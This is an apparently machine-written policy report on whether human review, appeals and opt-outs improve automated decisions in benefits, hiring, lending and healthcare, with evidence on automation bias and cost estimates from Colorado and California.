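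A larger experiment tried to find out how much people value each protection. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The features of each system varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each one raised the chance that someone would choose it:

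| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 29 |
| AI screens applicants, then a person decides among the rest | 26 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 29 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 13 |
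| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 13 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 7 |

Applicants valued an appeal nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people, and the same was true of an opt-out. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. This fits the view that people want to be able to answer back even when the system is fairly accurate. But Wang and colleagues note that applicants may instead have doubted whether an appeal would work at a company with such bad software.

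The second row of the table is a reason to be cautious about basing a law on these preferences. Under that system, nobody reads the applications that the software rejects, yet applicants liked it almost as much as one in which a person decides every case. They may have been responding to the words "human decides" without working out whether a human would ever see their application. A company could satisfy that preference without having a person read most of the applications it rejects.

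An appeal seems to make a rejection easier to accept. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people had a higher opinion of an organization if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

### What applicants did when they had a choice

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment in which choosing between a person and an AI had consequences, unlike stating a preference in a survey. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

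About 13,400 job applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, and nearly four in five chose the AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* suggests convenience as a possible reason, because applicants could book the AI sooner. However, applicants rated the AI as much less natural than a human interviewer, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

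This result may be consistent with the surveys, even though it seems to contradict them. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so applicants who picked the AI interviewer kept the human decider that job seekers in the American experiment valued most. Choosing the AI also did not appear to hurt their chances, because applicants whom the firm had assigned to it were 12% more likely to get an offer. The two groups also live in different countries and faced different questions.

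The experiment suggests that many people will accept software for one step of a process if the human alternative is slower. Wang and colleagues presented every protection as having no drawbacks, but real opt-outs usually take extra time. A low opt-out rate can therefore mean either that people are content with the software or that they find the human alternative too slow.

### What keeps people from using these rights

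Many people do not know they have opt-outs or appeals. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was higher among people on Medicare (58%) than among those with Medicaid (45%) or marketplace plans (34%).

Opt-outs depend on notice even more than appeals do, because people who receive a refusal at least know that something has happened. Nearly every traveler who answered the Algorithmic Justice League's survey said that no officer had mentioned the right to decline a face scan.

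Appealing can be hard even for people who know they can. Insurers usually give their reasons in medical or administrative terms, and the patient may need records from a busy doctor. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year told KFF that they had filed a formal appeal.

Delay also discourages people from contesting decisions. Patients refused a place in a rehabilitation facility often wait in the hospital, and an initial refusal delays care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge patients for each day in the hospital, so contesting the refusal can cost them money. A job or an apartment may be taken before anyone answers an appeal.

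Short deadlines have the opposite effect, because they shut out people who are slow to realize they need to act. Michigan's 30-day limit did this to people who had stopped checking their online accounts.

People may also fear that asking for a person will count against them, and sometimes they would be right. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi built from the interview experiment. In the model, an employer can learn something about how strong applicants think they are from which interviewer they choose. Applicants benefit from having a choice if the employer ignores this information, but if the employer uses it, weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment, even when they know their choice will be judged. A ban on penalizing people who opt out would have to cover this kind of inference, which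 is much harder to detect than rudeness from an airport officer.

### Who is least likely to appeal

Medicare's public figures don't show this directly because insurers report totals for each contract, not details about patients. One indication is that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Many of these residents are too ill to contest a refusal themselves and depend on a relative or the staff to do it.

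Having a professional contest a refusal probably makes a large difference. *Variation in medical claim denials* tracked bills that doctors and other providers sent to insurers. Medicare Advantage plans initially refused 10.5% of bills for professional services but later reversed 61% of those refusals, counting those that nobody formally appealed. The equivalent figure for prior authorization in 2024 was about 9%. The comparison is loose, since a corrected form may be enough to get a bill paid. But providers have billing staff whose job is to pursue refusals, and providers lose money if they give up. Among providers, the study found that those serving as a safety net for poorer patients fared worst.

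A Medicare patient can at least ask a doctor to file the appeal. The woman who lost her food assistance over a mistyped digit would have to notice the error, find the right form and write to the agency herself, in a month when she has less money for food.

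## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

If the woman writes to the agency and a caseworker reviews her file, the outcome depends on whether the caseworker can tell a wrong output from a right one. Review improves accuracy only if reviewers overturn more wrong outputs than right ones.

This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong outputs she sees and only 10% of the right ones. Her effect on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions depends on how good the software already is:

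| | Software right 70% of the time | Software right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs she overturns | 180 | 60 |
| Right outputs she overturns | 70 | 90 |
| Accuracy after review | 81% | 87% |

A reviewer who is six times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one greatly improves the weaker software but makes the stronger software, which is 90% accurate, less accurate. She corrects most of the stronger software's mistakes, but it produces nine right outputs for every wrong one, so she introduces more errors than she fixes. If software is right a share *a* of the time, and a reviewer overturns a share *d* of the wrong outputs and *f* of the right ones, she raises accuracy only if *d/f* is greater than *a/(1 − a)*. For software that is 90% accurate, *d/f* must be greater than 9.

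This is the arithmetic behind Huq's argument that review can add errors, though preventing wrongful refusals may be worth some loss of accuracy.

Reviewers can trust an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept an output that other evidence should make them doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software did not flag. Algorithm aversion leads reviewers to reject correct advice.

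### Judges and caseworkers with risk scores

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known criticism of human review. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected. Police in London, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail.

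Evidence from courts since then is more mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a randomized trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the hearings, the judge saw a recommendation, based on risk scores, to require cash bail or to release the person without it. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation 30% of the time when the judge had not seen it and about 25% of the time when the judge had.

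Seeing the tool's recommendation did not make the judge any better at identifying who would miss court or commit a crime. But the judge had good reason to disagree with it so often, because following it automatically would have been worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges. When they overrode the algorithm's recommendations, some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. These results are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

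The review found little sign that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, the scores influenced sentencing less over time. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, although judges have more independence than most people who review software's decisions.

Caseworkers who screen reports of child abuse have also done better than Green's conclusion suggests. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies of them. In one, workers were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the other, their judgment reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation from 20% to 9%. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher terms more often on Black defendants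 than on comparable white ones.

### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

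People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The gap was slightly larger when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as most reviewers do.

The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One team tested the same setup on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

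The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 newer papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and by a wider margin than before (−0.35).

These findings weaken the case for human review as a check on very accurate software. However, the experiments measure average performance on tasks with a known answer. A benefits agency may care more about a few disastrous refusals than about the average, and the two meta-analyses do not measure whether reviewers catch such refusals.

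### Newer evidence from benefits, medicine, hiring and credit

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment for someone seeking food assistance. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about the food assistance program's rules. The caseworkers worked for Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply, so they advise on eligibility but do not decide it. Those who answered without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%.

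The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But when a chatbot's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by about 18 points from the 38% caseworkers scored on the same questions without help. The drop was greatest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered correctly on their own. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

The reviewers also rejected good advice, answering only about 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Telling such reviewers to trust the software less would lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

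Doctors show the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below its unaided level.

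Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to notice than a misread scan. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates in each of several scenarios. The white and non-white candidates had resumes of equal quality. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose the two groups at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations that they thought were poor.

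These participants had little reason to reject any particular recommendation, because the candidates were about equally good. The bias was visible only in the pattern across many decisions. An auditor with hundreds of results could detect it much more easily than a recruiter with one stack of resumes, so human review is a poor substitute for testing the software.

Reviewers may not correct a biased AI even when they are warned about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, with recommendations from an AI. They told some participants that their AI took gender and nationality into account and could lead them to discriminate, and told others that theirs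 was designed to avoid this. Both groups followed the AI equally often. The fairer AI reduced gender bias, but reviewers still favored applicants of particular nationalities.

In lending, software could flag its least certain predictions for a person to check. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this would not reliably help applicants from groups on which the software has little data. A loan officer might know something that justifies overriding an uncertain refusal, but might also override an uncertain approval because of prejudice.

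Lee and colleagues found much less deference in a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models, which put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and their own professional standards to go on. They may simply have given the scores little weight, so the result doesn't show that they corrected the models' errors.

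### Reconsidering a contested case

Almost all of these studies test people who see an output as it arrives. In an appeal, more of the outputs are likely to be wrong, and the person affected can add evidence.

The first difference alone can turn a harmful reviewer into a useful one. Suppose 100 people appeal to the reviewer who lowered the accuracy of the 90% accurate software, and 40 of them were wrongly refused. If she overturns the same shares of wrong and correct decisions as before, she corrects 24 mistakes and adds 6 new ones. She now improves accuracy because people with good cases were more likely to appeal, even though neither she nor the software has changed.

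New evidence should help further, such as a letter from the employer about the mistyped digit. Green argues that review after the fact is unlikely to improve most decisions because people are bad at judging algorithms. His evidence mostly concerns reviewers who did not receive new facts from the person affected, so it supports his case against routine sign-off better than his doubts about appeals. His stronger objections to appeals are that many people cannot use them and that they come after the harm.

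Direct evidence is scarce. Lee and colleagues describe a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students needed attention. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. This suggests that people add something when they have such information, but the students were not contesting decisions.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help Colorado's unemployment adjudicators write questions to claimants and employers, then tested it on past cases. Staff rated it highly, and its results looked much better than the agency's historical records. But in a randomized trial, adjudicators who used the tool did no better or faster than colleagues without it, so the comparison with historical records would have led the agency to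 overestimate it. The trial measured the quality of the questions, but not whether claimants' answers led to correct decisions.

High reversal rates on appeal don't prove that reviewers correct the machine's mistakes, since insurers may reverse correct refusals. A better study would randomly assign contested cases to reviewers who either see or don't see the person's new evidence, and have independent experts judge which decisions were right.

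### What helps reviewers

People rely less on wrong advice if they must reach their own decision before seeing it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes this as the best-studied remedy, but notes that people prefer and trust designs that don't make them decide first. An agency could hide the software's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her view. This is easier before a refusal than on appeal, when she already knows the agency refused.

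Access to primary evidence helps if reviewers can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cited relevant passages to people checking the documents behind requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the person sued does not respond. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and finished 24% to 34% faster. Citations might work because, according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the pay stub should therefore help a caseworker more than a description of how the software weighs income.

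The evidence on time is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that earlier studies found conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias. In the food assistance experiment, caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without, so they did not use the suggestions to save time. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when each correction took extra work. Reviewers will probably also correct fewer errors if a form requires a paragraph to disagree but only one click to agree.

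Training may help, though few studies isolate it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

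*Man and machine* reports that in laboratory studies of crime prediction, people who learned immediately whether they had been right did considerably better than those who did not. Real reviewers seldom get this feedback. For example, a lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Reviewers also need authority to disagree, but it does not by itself make them accurate. The judges who did worse than the algorithm had full authority. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the hiring and banking professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

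American laws cover some of these conditions. Colorado's definition of meaningful review and California's test of human involvement both require reviewers to have authority, relevant evidence and an understanding of the output. Colorado also requires training. Neither requires reviewers to decide before seeing the output or to learn how accurate their own decisions are. Colorado tells reviewers not to default to the software, but an instruction is a weak remedy for a habit people may not notice. The EU's AI Act also names automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work, and caution that warnings might also reduce trust in correct suggestions.

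A regulator could instead test the reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends planting known faults and counting how many of them reviewers catch. A benefits agency could mix invented files into a caseworker's queue, some with wrong refusals and some with correct ones. The results would show what share of each kind she overturns, which the calculation at the start requires, and whether a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software is simply deferring to it.

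### Blame without power

Green's second objection is that a rule requiring human review can make faulty software seem safe enough to use, and then let the agency and its vendor blame the employee who approved the result.

Suppose an agency sends a caseworker 200 proposed benefit cuts a day, with only wage records to check them against. One cut is caused by a mistyped digit, and she approves it, as almost anyone would. The agency chose the software, her workload and the evidence she saw, but it records the decision as hers.

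This is a strong objection to using human sign-off instead of fixing the software. It is weaker when review is an additional protection, because removing the caseworker would not make the agency more careful. Lawmakers can also place the legal duty on the organization that deploys the system, as Colorado does, so that the organization cannot escape a penalty by blaming a careless employee.

Green would keep human oversight, but he would make agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. They could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process. An agency would then have to test its caseworkers with the software before relying on them to catch the software's mistakes. This could prevent another system like Michigan's, but anyone an approved system wrongly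 refuses would still need a way to appeal.

### Could a second AI do the reviewing?

A second AI system could check every refusal, including those nobody appeals, and fear of displeasing a manager would not affect its decisions. Its value depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Vaccaro and colleagues used one AI system to audit another's work for their 2026 analysis, but warned that models from different developers may still make similar errors.

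An AI reviewer needs accurate data as much as it needs a good model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that automatically checks whether California's food assistance decisions follow the program's rules. Such a system could catch an agency that applied the wrong income limit, but it would probably approve the cut based on the mistyped digit, since the stated wages were over the limit. To find that mistake, an AI reviewer would need the woman's letter or the employer's records, just as a caseworker would.

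AI reviewers also respond unpredictably to instructions meant to make them careful. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), language models reviewed other models' proposals in 288 test cases. When reviewers had to write out the total cost of the alternative they recommended, one model found the best answer more often (34 times instead of 24) and another less often (17 instead of 23). Both were small models, so the results are a poor guide to how well the strongest current systems would do, but they show that an agency would have to test an AI reviewer as carefully as a human one.

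Human review may work better when AI finds the evidence and a person decides what it means. The assistant for default judgments worked roughly this way, and it made reviewers faster and more accurate. Colorado's ban on AI assistance in human review could rule out a similar tool that would help reviewers find documents supporting the applicant's case.

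## What does human review cost, and when is it infeasible?

The cost of human review depends more on how many decisions reach a reviewer than on the price of each review. A law that lets people appeal a refusal may cost a twentieth as much as one that requires a person to check every refusal, even if the same staff do the checking.

### One lender under three rules

Suppose a lender's software decides 100,000 loan applications a year and refuses 30,000 of them. Each review by a trained employee costs $40.

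| Who gets a human decision | Reviews a year | Total cost | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% of refused applicants who appeal | 1,500 | $60,000 | $0.60 |
| The 10% of all applicants who opt out | 10,000 | $400,000 | $4 |
| Everyone the software would refuse | 30,000 | $1,200,000 | $12 |

The lender could probably afford 60 cents per application, but $12 might make small loans unprofitable. If refused applicants appealed as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024, appeals would cost $138,000. Appeals would cost as much as the opt-outs only if a third of refused applicants appealed.

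Opt-outs are expensive here because many of the people who choose them would have been approved by the software. If those who opt out are typical applicants, the software would have approved about 7,000 of the 10,000. The lender would spend $280,000 on human decisions that mostly match the software's.

Business groups object mainly to the volume of work. In Colorado, the law firm Ogletree asked whether an employer that rejects thousands of people would have to reconsider them all, and consumer lenders said they could not find and train reviewers in time. As the table shows, an appeal system addresses the first concern because the employer pays only for the reviews people request. The lenders' objection is stronger, because a news story about a faulty credit score could raise appeals from 1,500 to 6,000, and a lender cannot train new reviewers in a week.

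### Colorado's estimates

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) shows what reviews might cost a public agency. It analyzed a bill that would have let people see and challenge the data behind automated decisions. The staff expected the bill to cover, among other systems, one that gives risk scores to people on probation. They assumed that the bill would affect 71,000 of these people a year, that 10% would challenge the system's findings, and that each challenge would take 90 minutes. That is 10,650 hours of work a year, or six full-time employees.

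The staff estimated the total cost to the courts at $1.7 million a year for 14.1 positions. If the six employees cost the same as the average position, each challenge would cost about $100. At the same cost per employee, the lender's $40 would pay for about 35 minutes of an employee's time. At 35 minutes each, its 1,500 appeals would take half of one employee's time, and reviewing every refusal would take about ten employees.

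Telling people about the scores would have taken 7.2 staff positions, compared with six for answering challenges. The bill required a list of 20 personal characteristics for each person. A legislature that wanted to save money could therefore have simplified the notices before cutting back the right to challenge.

These figures are forecasts, and lawmakers may not have trusted them. The courts had earlier asked for seven employees to handle the state's 2024 AI act, and the legislature's budget committee funded half a position. Lawmakers reduced the 2025 bill to a delay of the 2024 act, according to GoWest Association's *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, so the forecast that 10% of people would challenge their scores was never tested.

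Estimates of what Colorado's AI laws would cost the state itself have varied enormously:

| Date of estimate | What it covered | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The 2024 act | No money for state agencies |
| August 2025 | The 2024 act in state agencies | $2.5 million to $5 million |
| August 2025 | The replacement bill, as introduced | At least $4.4 million, then $7.1 million a year |
| May 2026 | The 2026 act | $56,286, once |

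The first estimate was zero because analysts assumed the act did not cover any existing state systems, most of which applied rules people had written. Software suppliers then added generative AI to many of their products, and agencies disagreed about which systems the act covered. Denver7 reported that the second estimate stunned Representative Titone, who had sponsored the act.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) shows that the latest figure, $56,286, pays only for writing the rules, so it does not mean that human review is nearly free. The staff assumed that state agencies could comply within their existing budgets and would ask for more money later if they needed it.

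None of these estimates covers private companies. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. The criticism is fair, because an Attorney General who does not know what reviews cost will find it hard to judge when the cost is unreasonable. But Crenshaw also suggested that, if the duties were phased in, those with the highest impact, such as human review, should come first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies cannot provide it.

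### California's estimates

California's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the state's draft privacy rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, including $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits and $835 million for the provisions on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It did not estimate the cost of opt-outs separately.

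The $835 million estimate assumes that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, which would cost between $21,874 and $32,810. The number of businesses that would be covered was unknown, so the estimate is an average of three scenarios in which the provisions applied to 25%, 50% or all of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law.

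The calculation omits wages for the people who would make the decisions. Behnke and colleagues reasoned that businesses already had systems for customers who opt out of the sale of their data, and could extend those systems to ADMT. But an opt-out from an automated decision requires someone to make the decision instead, while an opt-out from a data sale only requires the business to stop selling. The lender in the example would spend more on one year of appeals than the assessment allowed for all its ADMT compliance in the first year. A business that makes few automated decisions might spend much less.

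The agency narrowed the rules in 2025 and revised its figures:

| | 2024 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses subject to the ADMT provisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| Cost of the ADMT provisions | $835 million in the first year | $448 million over ten years |
| Cost of all the rules over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

The automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) provisions are now 9% of the total, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The agency relied on its own "knowledge and expertise" to estimate that one business in ten would be covered. The $448 million is about $8,600 per business per year. This is close to what the original assumptions about developers' time would produce for 5,233 businesses, so the new figure probably leaves out reviewers' wages too.

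Business groups thought the agency's figures were too low. CMC (2024), in an analysis for the state chamber of commerce (CalChamber), objected that the first estimate counted only wages and payments to contractors and ignored how businesses and consumers might respond to the rules, for instance if lenders stopped offering small loans. CalChamber later called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and said that even this analysis projected that tens of thousands of Californians would lose their jobs.

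The job losses forecast for California's privacy rules are weak evidence of what human review costs. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* forecasts 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 and 358,000 more in 2037, but these figures cover all the rules together, and cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the cost. In a comment the agency published, the state's real estate agents warned of costs above tens of thousands of dollars per business, which home buyers would end up paying, but they were referring to the audits and risk assessments.

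The agency's estimate of the benefits has the same limitation. The agency expected the rules to save $282 billion over ten years, all from preventing cybercrime, and put no dollar value on correcting a wrongful refusal.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple calculation can show how serious a wrongful refusal has to be before a review is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a review corrects a wrongful refusal, and *H* the harm this prevents. The review costs *c*. There is also a chance *q* that the reviewer reverses a correct refusal, which causes a loss *L*, such as a loan that the borrower never repays. The review is worthwhile if

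*pH* ≥ *c* + *qL*.

Suppose a review costs $40 and has a 10% chance of correcting a wrongful refusal. It also has a 5% chance of reversing a correct refusal, which loses $500. Those mistakes add an average of $25 per review, bringing the average cost to $65. Since only one review in ten corrects a wrongful refusal, each correction must prevent at least $650 of harm on average for review to be worth its cost.

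The threshold depends heavily on which cases reach the reviewer. Take a reviewer who overturns 60% of wrongful refusals and 10% of correct ones, with the same costs as before:

| Share of reviewed refusals that are wrongful | *p* | *q* | Harm each correction must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.06 | $292 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | $1,417 |
| 2% | 0.012 | 0.098 | $7,417 |

The first row might describe appeals, if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The last row might describe a rule requiring a person to check every refusal made by very accurate software. Such a rule could still be worthwhile when a refusal means losing a home or necessary medical care, but not when it means going without a store credit card.

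The lender pays for the review and for the bad loans, while most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. Suppose the lender would have earned $300 from a good borrower it wrongly refused, and the refusal costs her $1,000 because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. With the original 10% chance of a correction, an average review earns the lender $30 and costs it $65, so the lender would not offer reviews voluntarily. But the review also saves applicants an average of $100, so its total benefit of $130 exceeds its cost. This is the main economic argument for requiring reviews by law.

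The formula makes explicit the kind of weighing that the Supreme Court described in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, but it leaves some things out. A single appeal may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of other people, which makes its benefit much larger than one person's loss. People may also value being heard even when they lose. And some harms, such as a false accusation of fraud, are hard to price.

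### Keeping a second process for a few people

A human alternative costs money even if hardly anyone uses it. Suppose a lender employs two trained reviewers for a total of $200,000 a year. Each case costs $40 if they decide 5,000 a year, but $2,000 if they decide only 100. The White House budget office accepted a version of this objection about cost in 2024, when it let federal agencies waive the opt-out requirement if it would cause them "undue hardship".

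The lender can reduce the cost by giving reviewers other work. The people it needs to hear appeals and take over when the software breaks down could also check a sample of automated decisions. This would give them regular practice, since someone who decides one unusual case a week may not become good at it. Several small lenders could share a team of reviewers.

Low demand is a weak excuse if the deployer caused it. Few people will choose a human alternative if they don't know about it or if it takes three weeks longer.

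### Delay and places that are already filled

An opt-out delays only the people who choose it. A rule that a person must decide before anyone is refused delays everyone the software would refuse, and if there are too few reviewers, some people get no answer, as happened in Medicare's pilot. With an appeal, the person who was refused has to wait, but everyone else still gets the software's fast answer.

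A single fault can create a backlog that lasts more than a year. Suppose the lender normally gets 125 appeals a month and has enough staff to review 156. If a faulty data feed caused 600 extra appeals, the staff could clear only 31 of them a month and would need about 19 months to catch up. The lender should instead fix the feed and rerun all the affected applications, which Colorado's August 2026 draft rules would have allowed when the software had malfunctioned.

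An employer can often resolve appeals before the job is filled by hearing them before interviews start. Suppose its software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the employer waits five working days before starting interviews. If 5% of those rejected ask for a review, 45 reviews at $40 each cost $1,800. Applicants rejected by mistake can then join the interviews without anyone losing a job offer.

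Holding an apartment during a review is harder for a landlord who could rent it tomorrow. If the rent is $1,800 a month, keeping the apartment empty for five days costs $300, far more than the review. It would also make the next tenant wait. A cheaper remedy is to correct the applicant's record and offer him the next suitable vacancy, though this does little for someone who needs a home this week.

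### Would fraudsters choose the person?

If people are easier to deceive than software, an opt-out lets fraudsters avoid the better check. Suppose 200 of the lender's 100,000 applicants are fraudsters. The software catches 95% of them and loan officers catch 70%. If all 200 opt out, 60 will succeed instead of 10. At $5,000 each, the extra 50 frauds would cost $250,000, on top of the cost of the reviews.

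An appeal does not automatically solve this problem, because it gives the fraudster a second chance after the software refuses him. But the reviewer knows that the software flagged the application and why, so she can ask for the right documents. A loan officer handling an opt-out may not have that warning.

Lawmakers have treated this risk differently. The 2024 federal memorandum let agencies refuse opt-outs from systems used only to prevent or investigate fraud, and Colorado's 2026 act excludes fraud prevention altogether. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed an exception for fraud and security from its opt-out rule. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, businesses had enough protection because they could offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, or deny opt-out requests they believed were fraudulent.

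The power to deny fraudulent requests works better against impersonators than against people who lie about their income, because someone who lies about income but gives their real name is still making a genuine request to opt out. California also bars businesses from requiring formal identity verification for an opt-out. A lender worried about fraud therefore has good reason to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out.

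But excluding every fraud-detection system goes too far. Michigan's unemployment system looked for fraud, and the people it wrongly accused needed human review more than most. An agency can refuse to let people opt out of fraud checks and still let them answer an accusation.

### Consistency in lending

Human review can also expose lenders to legal risk. A credit model applies the same formula to everyone, while loan officers may make exceptions for people they find sympathetic. Federal law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, and a pattern of uneven exceptions could violate it. In the experiment with hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reviewers favored applicants of particular nationalities even when the AI's recommendations were fair.

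More lenders now face this problem in Colorado because the 2026 act dropped conditional exemptions that the 2024 act gave some federally regulated companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). In return, lenders that already send the notices required by federal credit law do not also have to send Colorado's, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff. Human review may therefore be a larger new expense for these lenders than notices.

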